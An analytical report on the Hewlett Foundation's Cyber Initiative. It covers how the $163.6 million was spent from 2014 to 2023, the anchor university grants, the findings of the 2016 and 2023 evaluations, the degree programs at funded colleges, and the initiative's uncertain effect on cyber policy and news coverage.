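# The Hewlett Foundation's Cyber Initiative and its influence on cyber and AI policy

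## What the Cyber Initiative was and how it spent its money

The Cyber Initiative was a grantmaking program of the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, a private charitable foundation in Menlo Park, California. It ran from March 2014 to the end of 2023 and cost $163.6 million. It aimed to build a body of experts and institutions able to advise on cyber policy, which Hewlett defined broadly to include computer security, encryption, surveillance, privacy, net neutrality (whether internet providers must treat all traffic alike) and internet governance (who sets the rules for the network). The final accounts appear in Informing Change's *Hewlett Cyber Initiative Summative Evaluation* (2023), which Hewlett commissioned from the outside firm to assess what the program had achieved by its end.

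Foundations call this kind of work field building. The funder pays for the people, institutions and connections that a subject needs, and leaves the choice of policies to others. Because a field builder can't judge its success by whether a particular law passed, it is important to know what Hewlett thought was missing in 2014 and how it expected money to supply it.

### Why Hewlett entered the field

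Garcia, Steinbach and Kramer (2014) made the case for the program in *A Proposed Cyber Initiative*, a memo to the foundation's board dated March 27, 2014. They argued that a great deal of money was going into computer security but almost none into deciding what security policy should be. The Defense Department was reportedly spending $23 billion on computer security between 2014 and 2019, and the Department of Homeland Security had $500 million for cyber research in 2014. But several officials told the foundation's staff that few if any resources went into long-term policy frameworks. Most of the spending was reactive, as agencies built weapons and defenses and companies strengthened their own protections.

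Hewlett had also hired the security consultants iSEC Partners to interview banks, technology and telecommunications companies, healthcare organizations and energy firms. The consultants found that companies rarely told one another about attacks, although such reports help others prepare. The companies also complained that US government officials demanded information and gave little back. Garcia and colleagues argued from this that nonprofits had a role to play, because a system for sharing such information needs its users' trust, and both government and the industry's trade associations were suspected of bias. Think tanks were not yet an alternative, because the little cybersecurity money they had came mainly from companies, which tilted their research toward the effects of government action on industry.

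Garcia and colleagues identified three problems from their interviews. First, the field was so fragmented that its members had no common name for it. Officials said "cybersecurity," technical experts preferred "computer security," and much of the private sector said "information security" or "infosec." Second, the field had too few people who combined technical knowledge with political skill. Most interviewees could name only one or two people they would turn to for ideas, and usually the same ones. Third, the subject was too technical for the public and most policymakers to follow the arguments over solutions. One interviewee compared the situation to nuclear strategy before Thomas Schelling, the economist who helped develop the theory of deterrence.

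Garcia and colleagues based this diagnosis on interviews and one commissioned survey, and they were asking for a budget. The diagnosis may well have been right, but they gave no count of experts, degree programs or existing grants, so nobody could later measure growth from a baseline.

They asked for $4 million a year for five years, roughly a thousandth of what the Defense Department was spending on cyber. The money was available because Hewlett's five-year Nuclear Security Initiative was ending in 2014. The two programs were otherwise unrelated, as the memo explained.

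### From grants to better policy

A theory of change is a funder's account of how its spending is supposed to produce the result it wants. Hewlett's ran roughly as follows:

1. The foundation pays for independent research with a broad view of policy, and for meetings and information-sharing systems that bring government, companies and nonprofit groups into contact.
2. The research builds expertise, and the contact builds trust and coordination.
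3. Better-informed people who trust one another have better debates.
4. Out of those debates grows a field able to take on problems that no single sector handles alone.
5. Policymakers draw on that field and make better decisions.

The 2014 version stopped at the fourth step. The Hewlett Foundation made the link to policy explicit in 2016, when it published a refined strategy. Its new goal was a field that "catalyzes better policy outcomes," and it explained that it did not want a field for its own sake.

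Hewlett controlled only the first step. Every later step depended on other people, many of whom had their own reasons to take an interest in cybersecurity during these years. This makes it hard to tell how much of any change the program caused and how much would have happened anyway. Garcia and colleagues identified several ways the later steps could fail: government and industry might not want independent research, experts in different sectors might have no interest in meeting, grantees might fail to bridge the gap between them, and other funders might stay away. The plan called for an outside evaluator to assess the work after two years and again after five.

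The worry about other funders was serious because Hewlett never expected to pay for the field alone. Its four goals in 2014 were to attract new money, start a network of experts, support comprehensive analyses of cyber problems and fill gaps in research. Staff were to seek the new money themselves by talking to other foundations and showing them grants that had worked. They hoped that within five years industry and government would begin to fund some of the same organizations. Economists would call this crowding in, where one funder's money draws others into a field. A large early funder may also crowd others out by leading them to think they are not needed.

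Throughout the initiative, Hewlett described itself as issue-agnostic, meaning that it took no position on which policies should win. In 2014 this was partly because it did not yet know enough to choose. Garcia and colleagues thought it too early to promote any particular solution. They also declined to approach the subject mainly through privacy, even though Edward Snowden's disclosures about National Security Agency surveillance had just made privacy the most prominent dispute. Later, Hewlett presented its neutrality as a qualification for the work. Its strategy page described the foundation as a neutral player, free of the profit motives and daily emergencies that occupy companies and governments.

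Because Hewlett did not say whether it wanted stronger encryption or easier access for the police, "better policy" could only mean policy argued over more carefully and with more of the facts. That is a reasonable goal, but it is hard to observe. Hewlett was also not neutral about which questions to include, since it decided that surveillance and net neutrality belonged in the same field as botnets and stolen passwords.

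### Five objectives, then three pillars

The refined strategy of 2016 turned the four goals into five objectives. In the Hewlett Foundation's summary they were to:

- build civil society organizations that approach cybersecurity from several disciplines at once;
- educate current decision-makers and a new generation of experts;
- foster a network across industry, government, think tanks and universities;
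- fund policy research by people of differing professional and political views;
- bring in money from other foundations, government and companies.

Hewlett also dropped its early restriction to institutions based in the United States. It had learned that American grantees sometimes lacked credibility abroad, and it planned to pair them with foreign partners.

When Hewlett renewed the program in 2017, it narrowed the list again, to what Informing Change calls the program's three pillars. The first was strong institutions. The second was a talent pipeline of graduates with both technical and policy training who could work in those institutions, government and industry. The third was translation and communications, which meant putting expert knowledge into a form that decision-makers and the public could use. People in the field use the term "translators" for those who are fluent in both technology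 and policymaking and can explain each to specialists in the other. Across all three pillars, staff tried to make the field more diverse in nationality, political views and gender.

Two of the 2016 objectives, the network and the search for other funders, no longer had separate headings, but staff kept pursuing both. They did so in good part through what foundations call beyond-grant activities, the things a funder does besides giving money, such as introductions, meetings and training. Because these activities cost little, grant records are a poor guide to how much effort went into them.

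### The people in charge

Larry Kramer, the third signatory of the 2014 memo, led the foundation from 2012 until the end of 2023, a period that covered the whole initiative (Beaty, 2023). Eli Sugarman, a former State Department officer, ran the initiative day to day. He was the program officer by 2016 and later the director. When Sugarman left for the Oversight Board, which Facebook set up to rule on disputed content decisions, the Hewlett Foundation said he had led its cyber grantmaking for six years.

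Kelly Born succeeded him on February 1, 2021. She had previously worked on Hewlett's US democracy program, and had spent the year between the two jobs running the Stanford Cyber Policy Center, one of the initiative's largest grantees. Born left before the initiative ended to direct a new program on democracy and rights at the Packard Foundation, another large Californian funder. Sugarman returned for a time as interim director while working at Schmidt Futures, according to his VentureBeat biography, *Eli Sugarman, Schmidt Futures*. In April 2025 he rejoined the Hewlett Foundation as director of special projects under Kramer's successor, Amber Miller.

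### How $20 million became $163.6 million

The Hewlett Foundation announced the program in 2014 with the budget proposed in the March memo, $20 million over five years. In November it added $45 million, more than twice that budget, in grants of $15 million each to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Stanford University and the University of California, Berkeley. These were the first anchor grants, large grants meant to make one institution a lasting center of the field. Garcia and colleagues had hardly discussed this kind of recipient. Their examples of possible grantees were think tanks, two university research centers, the design firm IDEO and conference organizers such as TED.

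MIT proposed to develop measurements and models for policymakers. Schaffhauser (2014) reported in *Hewlett Grants $45 Million to Berkeley, MIT, Stanford for Cyber Security Policy* that Daniel Weitzner, who led MIT's work, likened existing cyber policy to environmental policy made without any means of measuring carbon. Stanford would focus on trust and the governance of networks through faculty seminars, working groups, research awards and new courses. Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity would begin with scenarios of what "cybersecurity" might come to mean.

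It is less clear why Hewlett tripled its commitment so quickly. Inside Philanthropy's *Hewlett's Is Upping Its Bet on Cybersecurity* (2014) pointed to that year's events, including the theft of data from the retailer Home Depot and the US indictment of five Chinese military hackers. This guess is plausible, but the foundation itself spoke only of "seed capital" for long-term thinking.

The 2017 renewal added $50 million over five years and brought the total to more than $130 million, according to Inside Philanthropy's *It's the One Big Foundation Taking on Cybersecurity Threats*. The Hewlett Foundation put the total at more than $132 million. Inside Philanthropy counted $67 million in awards through 2017. Adding the $50 million renewal makes $117 million, which leaves about $15 million of the foundation's total unexplained.

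Informing Change's final count, in October 2023, was $163.6 million, made up of $157 million in 344 grants and $6.6 million in 74 contracts for work that Hewlett bought directly. That is about $31 million more than the 2017 figure. Most of the difference may come from grants of $5 million to $6 million each that Hewlett made in 2022 and 2023 to four minority-serving institutions, colleges that mainly educate students from racial or ethnic minorities. The contracts could account for much of the rest, if the earlier totals counted only grants.

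Sources give several other totals for the same program. A 2017 speaker biography of Sugarman from USENIX, an association of computing professionals, gives $65 million over five years. Born's Hewlett Foundation staff page, *Kelly Born*, gives $130 million over ten years, the Packard Foundation's announcement gives $150 million, and Sugarman's current Hewlett page, *Eli Sugarman*, gives $160 million. The smaller figures mostly date from before Hewlett had committed the rest of the money, and the larger ones are rounded.

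### A few very large grants and many small ones

In the initiative's first years, most of its money went to three universities. The Hewlett Foundation's *Evaluation of Network Building* (2016), written by the consultants Camber Collective, put these three anchor grants at about 70% of the initiative's grantmaking approved by November 2016. That implies a total of about $64 million, with about $19 million going to other grantees.

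By the end the same $45 million was about 29% of the $157 million in grants. The anchor grants had not shrunk. They were one-time awards, and the rest of the portfolio had grown almost sixfold around them, to $112 million. The four late grants to minority-serving institutions then made the top of the distribution heavy again:

| Recipients | Grants | Total | Share of $157 million | Mean grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
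| Three anchor universities | 3 | $45 million | 29% | $15 million |
| Four minority-serving institutions | 4 | $20–24 million | 13–15% | $5–6 million |
| All other grants | 337 | $88–92 million | 56–59% | $261,000–$273,000 |

Seven of the 344 grants thus accounted for more than two-fifths of the money. The mean grant was about $456,000, but few grants were close to that size, because a handful of very large ones raised the average. The $380,000 that Harvard's Berkman Center received for work that included *Don't Panic*, a report on encryption, was more than the average grant outside the top seven. Universities as a group also received more than the first two rows of the table show. The Hewlett Foundation's *Building the cyber policy talent pipeline*, written before the late grants, counted nearly 60 grants to more than 20 universities.

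Hewlett's first grants to think tanks were small. In 2014 it divided about $2.2 million among several of them, including the RAND Corporation, the Center for a New American Security and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Staff later described this approach as "spread bets." When the program was renewed in 2017, they moved to fewer, larger and longer grants that gave recipients more freedom over how to spend the money. Informing Change names four anchor think tanks from this period: Carnegie, the free-market R Street Institute, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and the CyberPeace Institute in Geneva. Several years of flexible funding let a think tank hire researchers and keep a team together between projects, whereas a researcher on a small project grant has to find new funding after each report. The change also made the program depend more on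 a few organizations, and on whether they could find other funders before Hewlett's planned departure in 2023.

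## What interviews with grantees and experts found in 2016 and 2023

Hewlett commissioned two outside evaluations of the initiative, one after two years of grantmaking and one as it was closing. Both drew heavily on interviews, and the earlier one was much more critical.

### How the 2016 evaluation worked

Camber Collective finished its evaluation for the Hewlett Foundation in November 2016, and the foundation posted it in 2018. Upturn, which the foundation described as "Cyber experts," advised on the evaluation. Camber examined only one of the initiative's five objectives, the network of experts, which the foundation considered both the most important and the hardest to achieve.

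Camber spent more than 40 hours interviewing over 30 people, and promised them confidentiality. About half were grantees, and the rest were outsiders who knew the grantees' work or the field. Academics were the largest group, with 13. Six people came from government policymaking, five each from think tanks, advocacy groups and industry, and two each from the media, the military or intelligence agencies, and the "hacker" community. These figures add up to 40 because Camber counted some people in two groups.

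Camber had few documents to check the interviews against. Nearly half of the network-building grants were less than a year old, and half had no written report yet. Sugarman, whose program Camber was evaluating, helped draw up an early list of interviewees.

### Officials trusted people more than papers

Almost all interviewees valued fellowships that placed technical experts inside government. Former officials said they had spent their time responding to what arrived in their inboxes and had almost none for outside research, so when they needed advice they telephoned someone they already trusted. An expert who works in an agency becomes one of those people, and leaves with contacts and a better idea of how policy gets made. Hewlett was paying for Jonathan Mayer, a Stanford computer scientist, to spend 18 months in the enforcement division of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). Mayer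 believed he was having more impact there than in his earlier work, and Stanford colleagues called the fellowship transformative.

The doubters thought single fellows scattered across Washington would change little. They wanted groups of fellows, each staying at least 18 months. A few worried that agencies would co-opt the fellows. Camber suggested that Hewlett consider placing about 20 at once.

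Interviewees were much more critical of conferences. One influential expert went only to the dinners. The meetings they praised usually had no more than 30 participants, who met repeatedly and in private, and most aimed to produce a practical proposal. Harvard's Berklett Group, which Hewlett funded, met for seven or eight hours at a time and included intelligence officials, advocates, company staff and journalists. Seven interviewees independently named the Cyber Loop, a members-only online forum, as one of the most useful networks they belonged to. Hewlett did not run the Cyber Loop, so their praise is stronger evidence for this way of building trust than for the initiative.

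Grantees also liked Sugarman's constant introductions, though one found there were too many to follow up and felt obliged to try anyway. Some useful contacts cost little. One grantee brought an FCC policymaker to a university to hear academics discuss ten issues and to tell them which problems her staff were struggling with. The visit cost an estimated $5,000 and led to new research that was more relevant to policy.

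### Were universities the right recipients?

More than half of the interviewees, including many academics, doubted that universities should have received most of the money. They thought academics chose questions of little use to policymakers, made too little effort to reach them, and published too slowly to influence policy during the brief periods when it was open to change.

Every former policymaker whom Camber interviewed had deep reservations about most academic research on cyber policy. The government group had only six members, or eight with the military and intelligence interviewees, but former officials had been the intended readers of this research. One called the academic work "almost universally not useful" because its authors didn't know how government operated and had no access to classified information.

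Academics described the same problem. A widely respected expert at one of the three anchor universities said he would never advise a student to follow his career path. He had the mix of skills that Hewlett wanted, but he could not get tenure because no department had a place for his work.

Inside Philanthropy had made a similar criticism in December 2014, a month after Hewlett announced the grants. It warned that universities move slowly and that overhead costs can use up much of a grant. It favored giving the large sums to "policy shops that can move fast" and the smaller ones to academics.

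Kramer had by then explained the choice in a post for the Hewlett Foundation. To keep the excise tax on its earnings at 1%, the foundation had to pay out as much as $50 million more than planned before the end of 2014. Its board gave $5 million to Ebola relief, which left $45 million, the sum of the three anchor grants. The tax deadline explains the sudden tripling of the cyber budget better than that year's hacking news. Kramer argued that major research universities were among the few institutions that could use $15 million well at short notice. He also expected them to remain the main source of trained people and of long-term analysis independent of government and industry.

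These were serious reasons, but the deadline favored recipients that could take a lot of money quickly, not necessarily those that could influence policy. Two years later, Camber questioned whether any institution had been ready to spend an eight-figure grant efficiently.

### Two reports on encryption

Camber reported that mid-sized grants "generally rose to the top." Its main example was *Don't Panic*, a report on encryption by Harvard's Berklett Group, which argued that police and intelligence agencies would still have many sources of data as encryption spread. The evaluation puts the project's cost at $380,000 in one place and about $500,000 in another. Each anchor university received 30 to 40 times as much, but Camber thought the Harvard project had done as much to build the network and inform policy as many larger grants.

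MIT's *Keys Under Doormats* makes this comparison less convincing. The report was part of the work under MIT's $15 million grant and warned that giving governments guaranteed access to encrypted data would weaken everyone's security. Camber named it and *Don't Panic* as the two prominent successes in Hewlett's portfolio. It appeared in July 2015, only eight months after Hewlett announced the grant, so a large grant could produce results quickly.

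Nobody can say which report was better value for money. MIT's $15 million also paid for research, teaching and staff over several years, and Camber did not work out how much of it went into *Keys Under Doormats*. Camber chose *Don't Panic* after it had succeeded. To show that mid-sized grants generally do better, it would have had to count the mid-sized grants that produced little.

Both reports had well-connected authors. Interviewees attributed MIT's success partly to Daniel Weitzner's standing in Washington, and two prominent experts, Jonathan Zittrain and Bruce Schneier, convened Harvard's group. Both reports also reportedly had trouble reaching conservative policymakers. These similarities fit the view that the people involved mattered more than the size of the grant.

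Camber cautioned that the results of the $15 million grants were less clear partly because such grants take longer to judge, and that grantee reports contained too little evidence to examine the idea further. Two years is enough time to publish a report on encryption, but not to hire faculty, approve a degree and graduate a class.

### Left-leaning experts, famous names and thin budgets

Interviewees saw the network, including most of the people Hewlett funded, as left of center. Camber did not measure anyone's politics, but the perception mattered because officials who suspect bias stop listening. The problem became more urgent in November 2016, when Republicans won the presidency and kept both houses of Congress.

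Another complaint was that a few famous experts and people who had served in government dominated the advice policymakers received from outside government and industry. Some interviewees said the best-known experts would brief officials on subjects they knew little about instead of referring them to a specialist. One warned that Hewlett could damage the field by supporting people "with more influence than actual expertise." Camber attributed some of this to sour grapes and judged that Hewlett had the balance about right. Still, its advice to fund translators and "connectors," people with large networks who make introductions, would mostly help people who were already well connected, so Camber suggested favoring those who shared their contacts.

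Some experts thought Hewlett had spread its money over too many organizations. Three universities had received most of the money, which left the other grantees to divide the rest. One grantee was taking money from its other programs to keep its cyber work going and expected to cut back soon. Several interviewees wanted a reserve for sudden opportunities, such as the dispute between Apple and the FBI over access to a locked iPhone.

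Nearly half of the interviewees said that officials often heard good technical advice and ignored it, because acting could anger an important constituency and doing nothing carried little risk. Better expertise would not solve this problem, so these interviewees wanted more effort to inform the public, so that politicians would feel some pressure. Camber found the idea appealing but doubted that the initiative could afford it.

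### What Hewlett did about the criticism

Hewlett's response on political balance is the easiest to trace. The Hewlett Foundation's *R Street Institute* (2017) records a $439,000 grant for the free-market think tank to hire a national security manager. The Hewlett Foundation's *R Street Institute* (2018) records another $2 million over two years to create "a center-right institution for American cyber policy," and the Hewlett Foundation's *R Street Institute* (2021) records a further $1 million. The three grants total about 2% of the initiative's grantmaking. Hewlett was already working on the imbalance when Camber reported, so the evaluation may have sped up this change more than it caused it.

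Hewlett did much of what critics of thin budgets had asked when it changed its think tank grants in 2017, making them more flexible, which also helped grantees react to events. It paid to train journalists, a cheaper version of the public outreach that interviewees wanted, and funded more work abroad.

The 2017 strategy kept universities central but valued them mainly as a source of graduates. This did not address the 2016 criticism, which was mostly about research that officials didn't read. Hewlett remained issue-agnostic, as Camber had advised for the time being. A response to the complaint about famous experts is harder to find.

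### The 2023 evaluation

Informing Change began work in the summer of 2022 and reported in October 2023. It reviewed internal memos, earlier evaluations, outside studies of the field and survey data that Camber had collected. It also interviewed foundation staff, consultants to the initiative, other funders and a sample of grantees. Its six-page executive summary does not include the number of people interviewed or how they were chosen. The summary refers readers to a full report for details, *Findings from the Hewlett Cyber Initiative Summative Evaluation*, which does not appear to be publicly available. Hewlett's guide *Evaluation Principles and Practices* (Twersky, Arbreton and Trivedi, 2019) includes sharing findings publicly among its seven principles.

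The interviewees agreed that Hewlett had consistently met "the needs of the moment." They believed it had brought separate specialties together, increased research across disciplines and helped experts explain cyber issues to policymakers and the public. According to Informing Change, Hewlett succeeded because it funded work across the whole field instead of backing particular policies, few other foundations were paying for such work, and its own staff actively made connections. Grantees especially valued money they could spend as they saw fit. One said its organization would never have entered the field without Hewlett. Some think tank researchers had gone on to government jobs or testified before Congress.

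Informing Change found that clearer and more accurate information was available, but interviewees disagreed about whether it had improved policymakers' and the public's understanding. One grantee thought there were still "far too few" reporters who could cover the subject accurately.

Interviewees also had mixed views of the diversity work. Race became a priority only after the foundation launched a racial justice initiative in 2020. Some wished the grants to minority-serving institutions had come sooner, because those grantees had missed years of introductions and other help from staff.

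After nearly ten years, grantees also reported that the divide between technical and policy experts, one of the program's original targets, had narrowed but persisted. The Council on Foreign Relations' *To Build a More Capable Cyber Policy Field, Teach Policy to Technologists*, a response to a paper Hewlett published on the program's first four years, offered one explanation, arguing that people had written a great deal to explain cybersecurity to policymakers but much less to explain policy to technologists, who often dismissed government action by reflex. Most of Camber's interviewees had also thought it easier to teach policy to technical people than the reverse. But the Council on Foreign Relations piece described public policy as an older and better developed field than cybersecurity, and one that takes real study. Both kinds of knowledge take time to acquire, which may be why the gap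 remained in 2023.

### How far to trust the interviews

The two evaluations differ so much in tone partly because they drew on different people. About half of Camber's interviewees were not grantees, and former policymakers were the harshest critics. Informing Change does not list policymakers among the groups it interviewed, although some may be among the unnamed "field experts" it quotes. The more positive 2023 evaluation therefore can't show that officials had changed their minds about academic research. Informing Change acknowledged that grantees' effect on policy was hard to measure because so much advice is given informally or in confidence.

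Some evaluators criticized Hewlett even though it paid them. Camber's report did so, as did *Combatting Digital Disinformation*, an evaluation of another Hewlett program, which found no support for the assumption that building a single field was "both possible and desirable." Camber was involved in the foundation's own work, however. It agreed to help Sugarman write the strategy memo that followed its evaluation, and it later presented survey results to grantees together with foundation staff, according to the agenda in the Hewlett Foundation's *The Global Nature of Cybersecurity in a Changing World* (2019).

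The bigger difficulty is who gets interviewed. Grantees have received money and goodwill from the funder and may want more of both. Organizations that Hewlett turned down, or that gave up on cyber policy, might give a different account, but neither evaluation lists them as a group it sought out.

Most of the recorded criticism of the initiative comes from the people who spoke to Camber in confidence. Published criticism from outside adds little, and the clearest example that names the initiative is Inside Philanthropy's 2014 article. The Cato Institute's *The Lack of New Ideas* is harsher, complaining that "there is no progress in cybersecurity" and that academic arguments go in circles, but it is about cyber scholarship in general.

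### Did Hewlett cause the growth?

Interviews are fairly good evidence of what a grant did for one organization, since a director knows whether their center could have hired its staff without the money. They are much weaker evidence of what would have happened to the whole field without Hewlett, because no grantee could observe that.

Interest in cyber policy would have grown without the Cyber Initiative. The Hewlett Foundation listed some of the reasons on its strategy page, including the hacks of Sony Pictures and the Democratic National Committee and the WannaCry and NotPetya malware attacks. By 2016, when most of Hewlett's grants were too new to have had much effect, several of Camber's interviewees already thought the field was "clearly taking off."

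In *Marking the end of the Cyber Initiative*, the Hewlett Foundation asked whether it had generated a wave of interest or merely ridden one, and answered that it had done both. That seems right. The foundation also called the initiative "indispensable," while admitting that this was hard to prove. This is a much stronger claim, because it means the field would not have developed as it did without Hewlett. One expert quoted by Informing Change made a more modest claim, that the field's growth was inevitable but Hewlett made the response faster, more open and more productive. Informing Change found strong support for grantees' belief that Hewlett had "significant impacts." But its conclusion called the field's gains a cause for celebration whether the initiative had contributed to them directly or indirectly. On its page for the evaluation, the foundation summarized its contribution as having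 "played a role."

For a stronger test, Hewlett could have compared the universities it funded with similar ones that received no grant, or asked officials every few years whom they turned to for advice, without mentioning the foundation. A database of experts and their connections that Camber built in 2016 could have served as a partial baseline, but Informing Change does not list a repeat of that mapping among its methods.

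## What records show about institutions, graduates, press coverage and other funders

Grant records, course catalogs and counts of news stories are a useful check on the interviews because they don't depend on anyone's goodwill toward Hewlett. They can show that a center opened, what it teaches and who funds it now. They rarely show what would have happened without Hewlett, though in a few cases the dates alone rule out an effect.

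### The anchor universities after ten years

Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity is the clearest example of a lasting institution. Hewlett's $15 million grant founded it in November 2014. The center's annual report, *An Eye on the Future* (2023), tells the foundation, "We would not be here without you." Grantees usually thank their funders, but this claim is easy to believe because the center began with the grant.

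The center still produces scenarios, as it did when it began. In 2023 it ran workshops in cities including Kigali, Delhi and Washington on digital security in 2030. Its idea that spread furthest was Citizen Clinic, a Berkeley course launched in 2018 that trains students to give free security help to nonprofits, city governments and other organizations that can't afford it. The center then co-founded a consortium of similar clinics, and in June 2023 Google pledged more than $20 million to expand the network to 20 American clinics by 2025. The White House included clinics in its cyber workforce strategy.

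More than half of the people Camber Collective interviewed were doubtful about the large university grants, but those interviews took place before the clinic existed. The clinic's success partly supports Larry Kramer's argument that a research university could make good use of a very large grant, although Berkeley took four years to start the clinic and nine to attract Google. The clinics mainly train students and protect small organizations, so they don't address the complaint about academic research that officials never read.

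Stanford's record is more mixed. The $15 million paid for the Stanford Cyber Initiative, which the Stanford Cyber Policy Center later took over from. Kelly Born ran the center before she joined Hewlett's cyber program. In 2019 the university opened the Stanford Internet Observatory to study the abuse of social media. According to InfluenceWatch, a website critical of left-leaning funders, the observatory's seed money came from Hewlett and the venture capital firm Felicis Ventures.

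The observatory soon became part of a partisan dispute. Its researchers worked in a partnership that reported posts about elections to Facebook, Twitter and other platforms when they believed the posts broke the platforms' rules. A congressional committee alleged in a report that the partnership had labeled true posts by Republicans as misinformation and mostly left false posts by Democrats alone. Hewlett's neutrality about policy did not protect its grantee from accusations of bias. By mid-2024 the observatory had lost its founding director and much of its staff. Stanford denied that it had dismantled the observatory under outside pressure, but acknowledged that the founding grants would soon run out. The observatory had not replaced its first funders in time.

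MIT used its $15 million to build what became the Internet Policy Research Initiative, under Daniel Weitzner. The initiative was still operating a decade after the grant. Its best-known work from the Hewlett years is *Keys Under Doormats*, a 2015 report on encryption.

### Four colleges with grants that outlast the program

In March 2023 the Hewlett Foundation announced grants totaling more than $20 million to four colleges: Florida A&M and Spelman, which are historically Black; Florida International, which mainly serves Hispanic students; and Turtle Mountain, a tribal college in North Dakota. Eli Sugarman called the grants a "capstone" to the foundation's work on diversity. Three were for $5 million each, so Spelman's must have been slightly larger.

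| College | Plan in 2023 | What later records show |
|---|---|---|
| Florida A&M | A Cyber Policy Institute and a master's degree | Institute open; degree still in development in December 2025 |
| Florida International | More teaching, research and recruitment in an existing program | A program linking international affairs, engineering, business and law |
| Spelman | A minor in cyber policy, a speaker series and a path to graduate study elsewhere | A further $60,000 from Hewlett in November 2023 |
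| Turtle Mountain | A bachelor's degree in Cyber Law & Policy | A bachelor's in Cyber Defense and a master's in Cyber Law & Policy |

Florida A&M shows how long it can take to start a program. In November 2023 Hewlett gave the university $80,000 to search for a director, according to the grant record *FAMU*. Two years later an interim director was running the institute, as Johnson (2025) reported in *FAMU Cyber Policy Institute Expands AI, Cybersecurity Initiatives with Hewlett Foundation Support*. The institute had four faculty fellows and had just taken its first ten student interns, who built an AI product for a business. It was also launching two certificates and developing a bachelor's degree that students could extend by a year. Much of this work concerned AI in general, and the institute had not yet produced a graduate in cyber policy.

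Turtle Mountain created a degree sooner, but it was more technical than the one Hewlett had described. The grant record, *Turtle Mountain Community College*, describes a planned undergraduate major in cyber law and policy. Turtle Mountain Community College's *Bachelor of Applied Science in Cyber Defense* (2024) instead requires courses in Linux administration, firewalls and digital forensics, as well as cyber law and ethics. The college's policy degree is a master's. Turtle Mountain College's *Master of Applied Science in Cyber Law & Policy* aims to give Indigenous communities the legal and policy knowledge to shape their own digital future. Cyber Defense graduates get priority for admission, according to the college's 2026–27 catalog entry, *Cyber Law & Policy*. Students who complete both degrees would have the mix of skills that Hewlett wanted, perhaps in more depth than a single bachelor's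 degree could offer.

Florida International University had the easiest start because it already had a university-wide cybersecurity program. Its *Enhancing Cyber Policy Teaching and Research Capacity* describes using the grant to make existing courses more interdisciplinary and bring together researchers from different colleges. The grant record *Spelman College* also describes plans for a visiting "Cyber Scholar in Residence" and a grounding in cyber policy for undergraduates in any major.

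These programs still have Hewlett's money, so it is too early to say whether they will survive without it. Florida International's grant runs for five years from November 2022, and Turtle Mountain's runs for seven, until late 2029.

### From a fellowship into government

Jonathan Mayer's career is the best example of the path Hewlett hoped experts would take. After his Hewlett-funded fellowship at the Federal Communications Commission, he advised Kamala Harris on technology law and policy in the Senate and joined the Princeton faculty. In February 2024 the Justice Department made him its first chief science and technology adviser and chief AI officer.

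Hewlett can take credit for Mayer's fellowship, and the later steps in his career fit what former officials told Camber about the value of time inside an agency. But Mayer had trained in law and computer science and was already known for his research on online privacy, so he might well have reached a senior government job without the fellowship.

One career isn't enough to judge how well the fellowships worked. Berkeley's center reports that its past affiliates have become professors and leaders in industry, nonprofits and government, but its annual report doesn't give a number. Informing Change describes unnamed think tank researchers who moved into government. A fair test would follow all the fellows, including those who left the field, and compare them with applicants who narrowly missed a fellowship.

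### Seventeen degree programs

Hewlett paid Berkeley $52,000 in March 2023 for a six-month comparison of cybersecurity programs, according to the grant record *UC Berkeley*. The resulting study, Ho, Rabiei and White's *A Comparative Study of Interdisciplinary Cybersecurity Education* (2023), examined 17 degree programs, mostly master's degrees at universities that Hewlett funded. The researchers gathered public information about each program, then held two focus groups with people from the programs and from recent grantees.

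All 17 programs offered both technical and policy courses, and nearly all required both. Almost all covered law, foreign affairs and cyber risk management. In many, a quarter to a half of the courses were not specifically about cybersecurity. The programs differed most in how they taught programming. Some used bridge courses for students without a computer science background. Some focus group participants preferred to start with how networks and systems connect, and to teach programming as students needed it.

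More than a dozen institutions offer the kind of degree that Hewlett wanted. The study can't show that Hewlett caused this, because it had no comparison group. It drew mainly on grantees, and a grantee carried it out. To estimate Hewlett's effect, the researchers would have needed the year each program began, the number of graduates and the jobs they took, along with the same facts for similar universities that received no Hewlett money. They were instead writing a guide for universities that wanted to create or improve such programs.

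Informing Change also reports that enrollment had risen in grantees' cyber programs and that other universities had started their own. Its interviewees attributed the increase in programs at least partly to Hewlett, but said demand for graduates with cyber policy expertise was still low. The programs' graduates need employers to hire them, and Hewlett spent far more on training people than it could on creating jobs for them.

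Ho and colleagues found a related problem. The standard frameworks that universities use to design cybersecurity degrees give policy little coverage compared with technical subjects. They thought better coverage, and recognition from accreditors, would help move the field "from niche to mainstream." The Hewlett Foundation wrote in its closing statement that cyber policy was "no longer a niche area." They could both be right, since the foundation was describing public awareness and the researchers were describing education. But a university starting a cyber policy degree still has less guidance to draw on than one starting a technical program.

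### Press coverage

Hewlett also commissioned George Washington University to track news coverage, so it could measure the effect of its grants for explaining cyber policy to the public. The first report, Aday's *Covering Cyber* (2018), examined major American newspapers and network and cable news from 2014 to 2017. Later work extended the series, and the final report covered July 2020 to March 2023.

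Sean Aday, a professor of media and public affairs, distinguished "episodic" stories, which report an event such as a hack, from "thematic" ones, which explain why it happened and what anyone could do about it. He told the Hewlett Foundation that the difference affects how audiences think. Earlier research had found that people who see mostly episodic stories are more likely to hold individuals responsible for a problem and less likely to see a role for government. A country could therefore have a lot of cyber news but little public interest in cyber policy.

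Aday found that stories about cyber issues became more common, but news outlets rarely gave them prominence, and most were about hacking and security. Reporters mainly quoted the technology industry and the US government, and seldom quoted privacy experts, ordinary citizens or anyone from abroad. Hackers were usually portrayed as the villains, though governments often were too. The United States was the country most often portrayed this way in 2014, the year after Edward Snowden's disclosures. China took its place in 2015, and Russia did in 2016 and 2017.

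Only newspapers clearly improved, with a marked increase in substantive and policy-oriented coverage in the first half of 2017. Television news did not improve in the same way. Aday linked cyber's growing place in the news to the 2016 election and Russian interference, which are also the most likely reasons for the improvement in newspapers.

The larger trend has a similar explanation. The GDELT Project's *TV News Mentions Of Cyber Accelerated Since December 2014 But Not Soaring* counted uses of "cyber" and related words on CNN, MSNBC and Fox News. Mentions jumped in December 2014 and stayed above their earlier level, then rose again from December 2020. The first jump came just after the attack on Sony Pictures. Hewlett had announced the anchor grants only a month earlier, too recently for them to have had any effect. The second came as the public learned of the SolarWinds breach, in which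 hackers got into US government agencies through a software supplier.

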